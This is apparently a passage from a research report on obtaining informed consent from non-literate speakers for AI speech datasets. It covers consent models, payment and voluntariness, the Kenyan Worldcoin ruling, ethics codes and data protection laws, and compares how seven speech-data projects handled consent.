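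### One agreement, several choices or a return visit

Broad consent is the simplest arrangement for someone without an email address or a phone of her own, because she agrees once and needs no further contact. This is reasonable if a committee she has reason to trust reviews each new use, as in MalariaGEN. Without such a committee, she has to trust everyone who might download the file.

Tiered consent divides the agreement into separate choices, each of which Awa can refuse. *RedVox* (2026), a project that collected speech for safety tests in five European languages, asked for consent to release separately, so that people could contribute without having their recordings made public. Awa could manage that choice easily. But a project should offer her only choices that it can enforce. It can keep her recording off the internet, but if it publishes the file for anyone to use, it can't ensure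 that people train speech recognisers on it and don't clone her voice. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) notes that a dataset's licence is not itself consent to cloning, and its researchers restrict their cloned audio to approved projects. Each of Awa's answers has to stay attached to her file. A spoken record would serve better than a ticked box, and Peter (2010), in *Informed consent in the jungle*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, considers recorded consent often preferable to paper.

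Dynamic consent keeps the agreement open, and the project contacts people again when new uses arise, which usually assumes that they are easy to reach. CLEAR Global's *7.3 Informed consent* says contributors can get in touch at any time to have their data deleted or ask about downloads, which suits people who registered online. Reitmaier and colleagues found that most elders in the Banjara community had no phone or shared a basic one. A message to a shared phone might reach Awa's son instead and reveal that she had made a recording. A project could announce a new use on local radio, but it could not treat silence as agreement.

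A return visit before release is more realistic, and the Gambian findings on forgetting also support it. Parents in Mali suggested a second explanation once their children had recovered, and staff in Ghana waited a day or more before discussing the research in detail. Robinson also recommends negotiating publication later, when people have some idea of the material. For Awa, the best arrangement is probably one choice about release and one visit beforehand. Contacting her about every later use would be better in principle, but a project could rarely keep that up, and she would be worse off relying on a promise the project later broke.

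### A script, and the answers to expect

There seems to be no direct test of whether people, literate or not, understand "AI training" after a consent talk. The Banjara workshops come closest, but the researchers there formed their impressions from conversations. In *Recognizing Every Voice* (2025), a project with rural Bhojpuri-speaking women in India, trusted health workers explained speech technology in awareness sessions. The researchers concluded from their own judgment that the women understood. In medicine, *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes asking patients to say what an AI system adds to their care and what its limits are. The question is sensible, but so far it has only been proposed.

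The script below is therefore an illustration based on the evidence from medicine and linguistics. Awa would hear it in Bambara, as a recording of about two minutes.

> I come from a laboratory in Bamako. I am not from the agricultural service, and I can't do anything about your field. I would like to ask you about farming and keep what you say in this phone. We want to make a machine that can follow what people say in Bambara. A child learns by hearing many people talk, and the machine would learn from many recordings, including yours. Other people will be able to use the machine too. We would also like to put your recording where anyone in the world can take a copy, including companies that want to earn money. We don't know everything they will do with it. We will not give your name, but someone who knows you could recognise your voice. Someone could also use a machine to imitate your voice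 and make it say things you never said. I will return before the first rains and ask you again. Until then, we can still take your recording out. After that, other people will have it and the machine will keep what it learned, so you can't take it back, just as you can't gather back seed that others have sown. You can say no. You can also say yes to our machine and no to the copies. If you have a question later, Fanta at the health centre knows how to reach us.

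To keep the script's promises, Fanta must be a real person with a working phone number. The laboratory has to keep unreleased recordings separate, and it can't train on anything before the rains. RobotsMali retrained its model partway through transcription, so a project that worked the same way would have to change either its schedule or its promise about when training starts.

The facilitator then asks a few questions in conversation. The wrong answers in the table are guesses, mostly based on mistakes participants made in the medical studies.

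| Question | A good answer | A likely wrong answer | What the facilitator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will you tell your sister I came for? | He wants our Bambara for a machine | He came about the millet and will bring advice | Repeats that he can't help with the field, and asks whether she still wants to talk |
| Who could end up hearing you? | Anyone, even people you don't know | People in Bamako, like on the radio | Sends a recording of himself to a second phone and plays it there |
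| What could a bad person do with your voice? | Make it say something I never said | Nothing, because you won't give my name | Plays a clone of his own voice |
| What if you change your mind after the rains? | It will be too late for some of it | You will wipe the phone | Deletes his recording from the first phone and plays the copy on the second |
| What happens if you say no today? | Nothing, you will go next door | The chief would be unhappy | Stops the recording session |

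If, after a second explanation, Awa still doesn't understand that strangers could copy or imitate her voice, the project can use her recording only for its own model and not release it. She could then still take part without agreeing to a release she didn't understand.

If Awa says that the chief would be unhappy, the facilitator should not correct her, because she may be right. No explanation of the technology would make it easier for her to refuse.

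## Is agreement voluntary when people are poor or defer to authority?

If Awa says yes because the chief would be unhappy if she refused, her consent may not be voluntary, however well she understood the recording. Consent is voluntary only if the person has a real option to refuse. Coercion, undue inducement, exploitation and deference can each weaken that option or make it easy to take advantage of someone who lacks it. They need different remedies, though people often call all of them "pressure".

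### Threats, offers, bad terms and deference

Coercion means getting someone to agree by threatening to make her worse off if she refuses. A facilitator would coerce Awa by telling her that families who won't record will lose their place on the list for cheap fertiliser. He might not need to say it if everyone knows he keeps the list. Offering her money is different, because if she turns it down she is no worse off than before he came. Wertheimer and Miller (2008) conclude in *Payment for research participation* that offers of benefit can never be coercive, though they allow that payment may sometimes be an undue inducement.

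*How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* describes a weaker form of coercion, "coercion as subjection", in which a person's interests are partly set back because they are under someone else's will. Suppose Awa's harvest fails and recording is the only paid work in the village, so she talks when the facilitator tells her to, about whatever he chooses. Her consent can still be valid, but a decent project would reduce her dependence on him, such as by letting her choose the topics and hours.

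Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement. Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* summarises a stricter definition from the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, under which the person must also agree to serious risks to her fundamental interests. For example, a company might offer Awa a year's farm income to make recordings for a synthetic voice, and the money might lead her to stop listening when the company mentions the risk of imitation.

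Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. It can happen even if the person agrees freely and gains from the deal. A company exploits Awa if it pays her a tenth of what it pays an office worker in Bamako for the same hour of speech because it knows she will accept. She needs better terms, which a clearer explanation would not provide.

Deference is agreeing because someone with standing expects it, without weighing the request. If the nurse at the health centre introduces the facilitator, Awa may say yes out of respect for the nurse. It is sensible to rely on a nurse's opinion that a project is honest, so deference is a problem only if Awa feels unable to say no to her. (A community's own leaders can exert the same pressure, which raises the further question of who may decide for a community.)

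Confusing these problems leads to the wrong remedy. The main US rule on research, quoted in slides from NIH, the government's medical research agency, requires investigators to minimise "the possibility of coercion or undue influence". A committee that sees payment as coercive will probably cut the payment, which won't help a woman who is afraid of the man with the fertiliser list.

### Paying people who need the money

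Some people object to paying poor people because a sum a rich person would ignore can be very hard for a poor person to turn down. If the facilitator's money would pay for a child's medicine, Awa may agree to something she would otherwise refuse, and may not want to hear about risks that would make her hesitate. The two experiments in *An Offer You Can't Refuse?* (2017) provide some evidence for the second worry, since they showed that incentives bias the information people look for. But the paper also points out that a perfectly rational person could behave in the same way, so the bias does not prove that money impairs judgement. As a precaution, a project can still explain the risks before it mentions the sum.

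Emanuel and colleagues reply that, under their definition, only the serious risk makes an offer wrong. Paying people well for something reasonably safe is not wrong, and a study with terrible risks would be wrong even if it paid nothing. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch go further in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, noting that outside research, failing to pay for goods and services not meant as gifts is called theft. A project that cuts its payment to protect Awa still gets her recording, and she earns less. The cut may not protect her judgement, since someone who badly needs money may accept a small sum too. Many people also take a job because they have no better option, which doesn't usually make their agreement to work invalid.

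The reply is stronger than the objection, but it assumes that somebody has checked the risks, as an ethics committee does in medicine. If a speech project has had no such review and releases its files for any use, its payment may draw people into risks that nobody has assessed. The project should have the review done and still pay properly.

It also matters whether the money pays for work or for permission. Paying Awa to talk into a phone for an hour is like paying her for any other work, but paying her extra to let the project publish the recording gives her a reason to give up a protection. The project can avoid this by paying her the same whether or not she allows publication. That would be unfair if a company were making a synthetic voice, because her permission is most of what the company wants and it should pay her for it. In that case, she needs time to think and advice from someone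 who doesn't work for the company.

### Deciding before anyone explains

Many people decide whether to take part before they reach the consent procedure. In *Could the Decision of Trial Participation Precede the Informed Consent Process?*, Paré Toe, Ravinetto and colleagues (2013) studied a trial of two standard malaria treatments for children at a health centre in Bobo-Dioulasso, Burkina Faso. They questioned 560 parents and guardians as they arrived. Of the 162 whose children later entered the trial, 114 (70.4%) had come to see the research team, knew about the trial and had already decided to take part.

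Even that figure understates how ready people were. Of the 44 recruited parents who had not heard of the trial, 41 said they would join if asked. In all, 342 of the 560 parents had already decided to join and another 178 would have done so if asked, a total of 93%.

Most parents had heard about the trial from neighbours, who talked about free care and people helping children. Only one of the 112 parents interviewed later had first heard of it as a trial of medicines. Taking a child to the health centre cost about $0.60 and the malaria drug about $0.30, while almost half the population lived on less than a dollar a day. The research team charged nothing, and mothers said its doctors tested a child's blood, while other doctors only asked what was wrong. When asked why they had agreed, 67.3% of parents mentioned the "aid" the trial provided. Two months after recruitment ended, 40 of 70 parents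 said the trial's aim was to provide aid, seven said it compared medicines, and only two knew they could leave the trial.

The parents tried to get their children into the trial by coming early, sitting where the staff would notice them and asking acquaintances of the team to put in a word. Some hid the fact that their child had already taken medicine, which could have put the child at risk. Afterwards, 60 of the 70 kept their signed consent forms, and people generally believed that taking part would help them get into later trials or receive free care.

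These parents do not look coerced, since nobody threatened them and many competed for a place. Joining was probably good for their children too, because the trial used the drugs that Burkina Faso already recommended. Still, although the information sheet truthfully promised that a child whose parents said no would get the clinic's usual care, that care cost money.

A better film or a longer conversation at the clinic would have come after these parents had decided. The team had already explained the trial at length in the local language and answered questions, yet only 8 of the 162 could say why it was being done. Paré Toe and colleagues suggest that some parents may not have been interested in the details, given what they stood to gain. If so, a better explanation alone would have done little. A speech project should therefore correct what people have heard about it before it recruits, perhaps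 on local radio or at a market, so that neighbours pass on an accurate version. It should also leave a day between the explanation and the decision. Neither step would have made malaria treatment free in Bobo-Dioulasso, so the parents would have had just as strong a reason to enrol.

### Hoping for help and fearing to offend

Speech collection offers no medical care, so people have less reason to take part, but they may still expect help, like the Gambians who hoped for fertiliser or school fees. A facilitator who arrives in an aid organisation's car could raise the same hopes in Awa's village without promising anything.

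There is less evidence about fear. The Gambian participant who had thought that leaving would anger the doctors may have been afraid, as may the Malian parents who said their village leaders had decided for them, but neither study counted how many people agreed because they were afraid to offend someone. That would be hard to measure, since a person who is afraid of the staff is likely to be polite to the interviewer as well.

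### Iris scans for tokens in Kenya

A Kenyan court has ruled on whether people who are paid for their data can consent freely. Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency and digital identity project whose parent company, Tools for Humanity, scans people's irises. In 2022 the company told the Kenyan data regulator that the project's first phase was a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase", so some of the early scans were probably training data.

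In mid-2023, Kenyans who had their eyes scanned for Worldcoin received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50, according to the campaign groups that later went to court. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, an analysis from Strathmore University in Nairobi, puts the number of sign-ups at over 350,000 within a week of the launch. In JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023), the company describes overwhelming demand, with tens of thousands of people queuing over three days. The regulator said that the payment "borders on inducement". Long queues are consistent with both accounts, so they don't establish whether people were choosing freely.

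In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court of Kenya found that people's consent to the company's use of their data was not free, specific or informed. The company had argued that people took part voluntarily and with informed consent, and that it had not given them ordinary currency for their data. Justice Aburili wrote that the tokens it offered instead could be an irresistible incentive for vulnerable people who did not know their privacy rights, and described the scheme as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". She also found that the disclosures were vague and that the company's agents had often installed the app and accepted the terms on people's behalf. The company committed other breaches too, including continuing to process data after the regulator had told it to stop.

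The ruling is weaker on inducement than on disclosure. The judge reasoned that people might have felt they had to agree to get the reward, but that is true of everyone who works for wages. Organisations brought the case, so her conclusion concerned what people might have felt. By Emanuel's definition, the tokens would be an undue inducement only if the scans carried serious risks. The agents' conduct is much easier to judge, because an agent who accepts the terms on someone else's phone has not obtained that person's consent, whatever he pays them.

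The court banned the companies from collecting more data with the Orb if they induced consent with the cryptocurrency or had not properly assessed the risks. It did not rule on whether a modest cash payment with a clear explanation would be acceptable. It ordered the companies to destroy the data they had already collected within seven days, under the regulator's supervision. The regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment. According to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026), Worldcoin would like to resume under a revised framework, and the regulator says any new processing must comply strictly with the law.

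*Guidance Notes on Biometric Data* (2025), from the regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), defines biometric data to include voice recognition. For consent to be freely given, it requires a genuine choice and no negative consequences for refusing. A sensible reading is that refusing must not deprive a person of anything she already has or would have received anyway. If missing out on a payment also counted as a negative consequence, nobody could validly agree to a paid recording.

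### Checking whether people can refuse

A speech project can check most of this before it records anyone. The questions below are partly drawn from the cases above.

| Question | Sign of trouble | What the project can change |
|---|---|---|
| What would she lose by refusing? | Something she already had, or would have received anyway | Guarantee it to everyone in public, before recruiting |
| Does the recruiter control a service she needs? | He is her nurse, teacher or employer, or he keeps a list for aid | Send somebody else to ask |
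| Who will learn her answer? | An official or a senior relative is sitting in the courtyard | Offer to ask her in private, or let her refuse by not turning up the next day |
| What does she think he came for? | Help with the millet, or a job | Correct this, and leave a day before asking for a decision |

Offering privacy is safer than insisting on it, since some of the Kenyan mothers disliked being taken aside for the quiz. The project could also pay a small sum to everyone who listens to the explanation, so that no one has to agree in order to be paid for that time. If a fifth of people refused, recruiting 512 speakers would take 640 conversations, which means 128 extra payments.

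Projects should also count refusals, but the number is easy to misread. If all 512 people said yes, the project could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.6% of similar people would refuse, but it would not know whether the 512 liked the idea or didn't dare to decline. In Burkina Faso, none of the 70 parents had considered leaving the trial, but 68 of them did not know that they could. Some refusals go uncounted. Paré Toe and colleagues write that every parent they approached agreed to take part in their study, yet their table lists nine who refused or were unable to answer a survey. People can also refuse by gradually contributing less, as members of the Banjara community did.

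A project learns more from comparing refusal rates between facilitators than from a single rate. Suppose 15% of people refuse one facilitator, while in a similar village 30 people in a row agree when another asks. If people in both villages were equally willing and decided independently, 30 agreements in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The project should then find out what the second facilitator is saying and who is with him when he says it.

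A high refusal rate is also limited evidence that agreement was voluntary. It shows that some people felt able to say no, but they may be the ones who could do without the money, and the poorest may still have agreed because they needed it. Some of those who refused may have been deferring to a husband or reacting to a rumour.

The number of contributors who withdraw at the return visit before release is the best measure of whether agreement was voluntary, because by then people like Awa have been paid and lose no money by changing their minds. If many withdraw, the payment was probably the main reason some of them agreed, although others may just have had time to think.

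## What do research rules and data laws require when a person cannot read?

Even if Awa has understood the explanation, felt free to refuse, and agreed, the project still needs evidence of her agreement. This is usually a signature under a text, which she can't read. Two sets of rules govern what a project may do instead. Research ethics codes bind people who study other people, and ethics committees apply them. Data protection laws bind organisations that hold information about identifiable people, and regulators and courts enforce them.

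### What the ethics codes require

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the best-known code for medical research, requires a researcher to make sure that a person has understood the information before asking for consent, and then to document the answer on paper or electronically. If the person cannot answer in either form, the researcher must still make sure that they understand, and "the non-written consent must be formally witnessed and documented".

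The Declaration also requires an ethics committee to approve any database that stores identifiable data for many indefinite uses, and to monitor its continued use. No committee could monitor how people use a corpus that anyone can download, so a team that recorded stroke patients and published the files openly would struggle to comply. Awa's talk about millet falls outside the Declaration, which applies only to medical research.

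The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans*, published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), are more detailed. They generally require a signed form, and researchers must justify any exception to an ethics committee. When someone consents aloud, either a witness or the person who asked for consent certifies it. Awa's facilitator could therefore certify her consent himself, which would protect her little more than if he ticked a box for her.

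The CIOMS guidelines are stricter about understanding. Researchers have to establish that each person adequately understands the material facts, and they should use evidence-based methods. In long studies they should check at set intervals that people still want to take part, which is another reason for a return visit. Under the guidelines, everyone also gets a written leaflet to take home. Awa would need a literate relative to read it to her, and it would probably be in French, so a recording she could replay would serve her better.

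### Thumbprints, witnesses and recordings

To take a thumbprint, the facilitator explains the form aloud, writes the participant's name on it, inks her thumb and presses it to the page. The print proves only that she touched the paper, not what anyone told her or whether the explanation matched the form. The Malian parents in Krosin's study had all consented by thumbprint, but few knew they could withdraw their children.

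People can also misunderstand what the thumbprint means. In discussion groups after the Gambian film trial, participants broadly agreed that signing or thumb-printing the form committed them to the research. *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* quotes one who said that anyone who puts a hand to the paper has "promised to be part of the study". If Awa thinks of her thumbprint as a promise, she may feel unable to take her recording back when the facilitator returns.

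The fullest rules on witnesses come from drug trials. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of an international standard, sets out what happens when a participant is unable to read:

1. An impartial witness attends the whole discussion, in person or remotely.
2. A member of the trial team reads out and explains the form and any other information.
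3. The participant agrees aloud and, if able to, signs and dates the form.
4. The witness signs and dates it too, attesting that the team accurately explained the information, that the participant "apparently understood" it, and that she agreed freely.

*Impartial Witness*, a glossary entry from the clinical research association ACRP, gives the standard's definition. The witness must be independent of the trial, free from unfair influence by the people running it, and able to read the form. WHO's *Information for Researchers Concerning Informed Decision Making* (2023) also requires a literate witness, who confirms that the participant understood.

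A witness can honestly confirm that somebody spoke the words, but can only guess whether the listener understood them. The standard requires the witness to confirm only that the participant "apparently" understood, and it doesn't require the witness to ask the participant any questions. A witness at the South African schizophrenia study could not have reliably told which participants would fail the nurses' first test.

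An independent witness is also hard to find in a village. The people there who can read a French form are likely to be the teacher, the nurse and perhaps the chief's son, and Awa may not want to refuse in front of any of them. Letting witnesses attend remotely helps. Wherever there is a signal, a Bambara-speaking teacher from another town who has no power over her could listen by phone.

For recorded oral consent, the facilitator starts recording before he explains anything. He plays the explanation, goes through teach-back with Awa, and then asks whether she agrees to the recording and, separately, to its release. The file proves what both of them said, in the language they used, and a Bambara speaker from outside the project can check it years later. It is the only one of the three records that can contain evidence of understanding, because it includes her own account of what she was told.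 A project that records only her final "yes" loses that evidence.

Such a recording links Awa's name to her voice, so anyone who obtained it could find her in the public corpus. The project therefore has to store it separately and restrict access. It's unclear whether a sound file meets the Declaration of Helsinki's requirement for electronic documentation or counts as non-written consent that needs a witness. A cautious medical project would use both a recording and a witness.

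### The American short form

In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule governs research that federal agencies carry out, fund or regulate. Its section on documentation, *45 CFR § 46.117* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), normally requires a signed consent form, which the researcher may read aloud. It also allows a short form stating that the required information was presented orally. The ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), approves a written summary of what the researcher will say. The participant signs the short form, the researcher signs the summary, and a witness to the presentation signs both.

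This ties the participant's signature to a text that a board has approved, which the CIOMS certificate does not. But the section doesn't require the witness to be independent of the researchers or to judge whether the participant understood. If the participant's language is unwritten, the board approves a summary in English, but the participant hears an interpreter's version of it. A recorded explanation, checked by a second speaker of the language, would ensure that the participant hears an accurate version of what the board approved.

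The board can also waive the signature if the signed form would be the only record linking a person to the study and the main danger would be a leak. It can do the same if the research carries minimal risk and involves nothing that normally requires written consent outside research. The ground that best fits Awa covers communities "in which signing forms is not the norm", provided that the risk is minimal and the researchers document consent in some other way. In every case, the researcher must still explain the study and ask for consent.

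Awa's case would depend on what counts as minimal risk. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines it as risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations. Talking about millet easily meets that definition, but publishing a recording that strangers could use to clone her voice probably doesn't. A board could decide otherwise, because under the rule boards should disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces, and a board might put voice cloning in that category. That would be a mistake, since the danger comes from the released file itself and falls on the person who was recorded. It would be better to assess the recording and the release separately.

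### Four data protection laws

Data protection laws cover a voice recording if somebody could identify the speaker from it. Mali has had a data protection act since 2013. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would also protect Awa if a company established in the EU were responsible for the recording, because it covers such companies wherever they record people. The table compares the GDPR with the laws of India, Kenya and Nigeria.

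| Law | Language and form of the explanation | Is a speaker of an unwritten or unlisted language covered? | May a company rely on something other than consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR (2016) | Intelligible, in clear and plain language, in writing or by other means | Yes, and there is no list of languages | Yes, its legitimate interests |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) and Rules (2025) | Clear and plain, with the option of English or one of 22 listed languages | Yes, but she has no right to a notice in her own language | Rarely |
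| Kenya: Data Protection Act (2019) and General Regulations (2021) | Simple and understandable, in writing, speech, audio or video | Yes | Yes, its legitimate interests |
| Nigeria: Data Protection Act (2023) | Clear, simple and in an accessible format; the person may consent aloud | Yes | Yes, its legitimate interests, unless she would not reasonably expect the use |

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the organisation must be able to prove that it obtained consent. A French company could not prove informed consent with a thumbprint on a French form that the person could not read. But the company may not need consent. It can instead rely on its legitimate interests, meaning a purpose of its own that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh. It must still tell them what it is doing, and they may object.

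AI developers already often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for processing personal data, though the legality of this has been disputed (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed a position on changing the GDPR (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their draft would explicitly allow developers to process personal data for AI on this basis. It is not yet law. Negotiations have to wait for the European Parliament's own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which Cornelißen expects in February 2027. The campaign group noyb attacked the plan as "digital expropriation" in a headline (*AI*, 2026).

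The choice of legal basis matters more for Awa than for most Europeans. If a company needs her consent and explains itself badly, it has no permission. If it relies on legitimate interests, her silence leaves it free to continue, and she can object only if she has understood that there is something to object to and knows whom to tell. The safeguard depends on her taking the initiative, which is hardest for somebody without a phone or a written language. (Whether an objection could reach a model that has already learned from her voice is a separate question.)

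Another part of the draft could take a published corpus partly outside the GDPR. Data without names would no longer count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people they came from. A developer who downloaded Awa's unnamed recording might argue that the law doesn't apply to him, and he may well be unable to identify her, but he could still clone her voice.

India takes nearly the opposite approach. Kaur, Mathew and colleagues, in *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem*, describe its act as centred on consent, with exceptions too narrow to cover most commercial uses. They are unsure whether the act's research exemption extends to AI training. Another exception covers data that a person has voluntarily provided for a stated purpose without indicating any objection, and a company might argue that this includes anyone who talks into its phone. That reading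 would greatly weaken the consent rule, so a regulator ought to reject it.

The weakness in India's data law is language. People can ask for the notice in English or any of the 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule to the constitution, but the 2011 census recorded 121 languages. The Schedule includes Sanskrit but not Gormati, the Banjara language. A Banjara grandmother is entitled to a notice in Marathi, which she may not be able to read. The 2025 Rules require the notice to be plain and self-contained and to link to a website or app for withdrawing consent, but they add no languages. Under their published timetable, these duties take effect in May 2027. Kaur and colleagues recommend paying local intermediaries to translate notices and obtain consent in people's own languages. This would help, but companies could comply with the law without doing so.

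Kenya's regulations suit an unwritten language best because they expressly allow the explanation to be given orally or in an audio or video message. Awa's two-minute recording would qualify if she lived there. Kenya also treats biometric data as sensitive and protects it more strictly, but it is unclear whether this covers every speech recording or only those used to recognise the speaker. When a company relies on consent, the courts can examine how it obtained that consent, as the Worldcoin ruling showed.

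Nigeria's act has the most useful limit on legitimate interests, the legal basis that lets a company use data without consent. A company can't rely on it if the person would not reasonably expect their data to be used that way. Someone who has never heard of a trained model can't expect their speech to be used to train one, so a company collecting speech in a Nigerian village would have to explain the training even if it didn't rely on consent. The condition protects a graduate in Lagos much less, because they probably do expect this use.

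### The same session with two collectors

Suppose an American university with a federal research grant and an American company with no federal money both want an hour of Awa's speech. Both will train the same kind of speech recogniser and publish the recordings. The company hires a contractor in Bamako. Mali's data protection act applies to both, but the Common Rule applies only to the university.

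| Stage | University team | Company's contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | A board of at least five people, one of them from outside the university, reviews the plan or finds it exempt | Nobody outside the company has to review it |
| Explanation | If the study is not exempt, the board approves what the team will tell her | The contractor chooses the words, within data protection law |
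| Record of her agreement | A short form and a witness, or another record that the board accepts | Whatever the company thinks would satisfy a regulator |
| A change of plan, such as building a synthetic voice | The board has to approve it first | The company decides whether its legal basis covers it |

Awa answers the same questions and faces the same risks to her voice in both cases, but only the university has to persuade someone else beforehand that those risks are acceptable.

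The university's advantage can shrink, however, because the Common Rule's requirements for consent forms and witnesses don't apply to exempt interviews. According to the HHS text, interview research is exempt if nobody could readily identify the speakers from what the researcher records. It is also exempt if disclosing their answers would not reasonably expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. A conversation about millet might qualify under the second condition. If neither condition holds, a study can still be exempt after a limited review that covers only privacy and confidentiality. A university may impose its own consent requirements on exempt interviews.

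Publication weakens the protection further, because research that reuses identifiable information is exempt if the information is publicly available. Once the university has posted Awa's recording, another laboratory could use it in research on voice cloning without asking her or a board.

The Common Rule applies to research with federal involvement, whether or not a university carries it out. A contractor collecting speech under a federal research grant would be covered, but a professor working for a company might not be, though many universities review such work anyway. The rule's definition of research also excludes authorised operational activities in support of intelligence or defence, and each agency decides which activities qualify. An agency might therefore be able to collect Bambara recordings without review if it wanted them for searching intercepted calls.

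One argument for treating researchers more strictly than companies is that medical researchers ask people to bear risks for the benefit of others, while a company that pays for an hour of speech resembles any other employer. But this doesn't justify treating the two collectors here differently, since both want the same recording for the same purpose and both could pay for it. Ethics review also has faults, such as the Ugandan reviewers' concern that Deaf women should consent in writing. Data protection law provides a regulator that can pursue a company long after the recording, which a review board doesn't. But in the Worldcoin case the regulator acted only after the scanning had begun, whereas a review board would have assessed the project beforehand.

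Without a board, the speaker's protection depends heavily on the wording of the agreement. Kaur and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Baidu recorded 9,600 speakers under agreements that covered internal use but excluded public release. When a legal review found this, it was practically impossible to track down thousands of people and ask for broader permission. Kaur and colleagues present the case as a licensing problem, but the agreement protected the speakers by limiting what the company could do with their voices. Awa would have only the contractor's spoken promise, and unless somebody recorded it, she could not show later what he had said.

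## How do speech-data projects obtain consent now?

Researchers usually publish a paper about a speech dataset when they release it, and these papers are the main public record of how the speakers consented. Most cover consent in a paragraph or less.

### Seven projects side by side

Two recent collections belong to the same programme as RobotsMali's Bambara recordings. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,677 people in five Kenyan languages. *Swivuriso*, the South African dataset, has about as many hours in seven languages.

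For *NaijaS2ST* (2026), Maltais, Jeon and colleagues had 284 people read sentences aloud in English and four Nigerian languages, to train and test speech translation. For *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition* (2026), Wiafe, Ekpezu and colleagues collected 50 hours of speech in Akan, a major Ghanaian language, from people who stammer or who have cerebral palsy, a cleft palate or speech problems after a stroke. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) presents a Bangladeshi government corpus of 42 language varieties.

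*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project of Google and the University of Western Australia. Aboriginal English is the variety of English that most Indigenous Australians speak. The largest collection is *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024), which contains 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 22 Indian languages.

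The table covers the main text of each paper. A project may have done things that its paper leaves out.

| Project | Form of consent | Read or heard | Language | Community involvement | Payment to speakers | Licence | Route to withdraw | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AfriVoices-KE* | Acceptance in an app | Read, with a spoken briefing | Not stated | Local recruiters; community leaders advised on content | $16 per accepted hour | CC BY 4.0, with a ban on some uses | None described | None described |
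| *Swivuriso* | Signed contract | Not stated | Not stated | Local coordinators; native speakers wrote prompts | Varied by language, no rates given | CC BY 4.0, with a use statement | None described | None described |
| *NaijaS2ST* | "Informed consent", no details | Not stated | Not stated | Coordinators recruited people they knew | $15 for about 250 sentences | Open, licence not named | None described | None described |
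| Akan impaired speech | Acceptance in an app | Read, with a spoken briefing | Not stated | Speech therapists, caregivers, local institutions | Paid, no amount given | Public, licence not named | Form gives a right but the paper gives no procedure | None described |
| *Oral to Web* | "Informed consent", no details | Not stated | Not stated | Meetings beforehand; review of finished data | None mentioned | Open access, licence not named | Left to future phases | None described |
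| Aboriginal English | Consent form | Not stated | Not stated | Indigenous advisers, prompt designers and screeners | Paid, no amount given | Open access expected, subject to advice | None described | None described |
| *IndicVoices* | Signed form | Heard, then signed | Speaker's own | Local recruiters and coordinators | Local half-day wage | CC BY 4.0 | None described | None described |

### Reading the terms in an app

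The Kenyan project required contributors to read and accept its terms in an app before they could create a profile. Staff also briefed people and took their questions, so someone who couldn't read could have heard a summary, but she would still have accepted terms that only her helper had read.

Few people with low literacy took part. According to Wanzare and colleagues, 64% of contributors had tertiary education and 2.6% had only primary schooling. They give no separate figure for people who had never been to school. The consent terms were probably not the main cause, since the app failed on older budget phones, some tasks required reading sentences aloud, and a quarter of the contributors were students. Part of the case for the project was that literacy varies in Kenya and oral traditions matter there, but it recorded few of the people who would gain most from talking to a phone instead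 of typing.

The Ghanaian project also made people read and accept the consent form in an app. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages* (Salihs, Wiafe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the project's pilot, reports that the team recorded audio versions of its written prompts for participants who could not read Akan, but it describes no audio version of the consent form. This is odd, because the team prepared 1,000 text prompts, and the form is a single text that everybody needed.

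Many participants in the pilot needed help with the device, so a therapist, caregiver or researcher may sometimes have explained the form and pressed the button for them. Some participants had cognitive impairments. The team measured cognitive ability to decide whom to record first, but Salihs and colleagues do not say whether it also used the results to judge who could consent.

The risk to speakers was greater than in Awa's case, because the published files list each speaker's medical condition, age and gender. Only one speaker in the pilot, a man, had a cleft palate, and an acquaintance could probably identify him from these details without hearing his voice.

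The Indian project did more for people who don't read. Javed and colleagues set a minimum quota of 15% for speakers with no schooling, which would be about 2,400 contributors if the project met it. A local recruiter first told people about the purpose and the pay. Then a coordinator, usually a young graduate who spoke the language, explained both again in person, along with the task and the time involved, before asking for a signature. An ethics committee had recommended giving all instructions in the participants' own language. The app left out the reading tasks for anyone who registered as able to speak a language but not read it.

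Awa could have managed this procedure more easily than any of the others, but it is less clear what she would have learned from it. Javed and colleagues' list of what the coordinators explained doesn't include the fact that the team would publish the recordings under a licence that lets anyone copy and sell them. The coordinators did tell people about "potential uses", which may have covered this.

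### Careful checks on the audio

None of the seven papers reports testing whether contributors understood what they had agreed to, though the same projects checked their recordings carefully. The Kenyan app measured background noise before it would record, reviewers listened to each clip, and senior reviewers checked their decisions. In India, a central team listened to every file.

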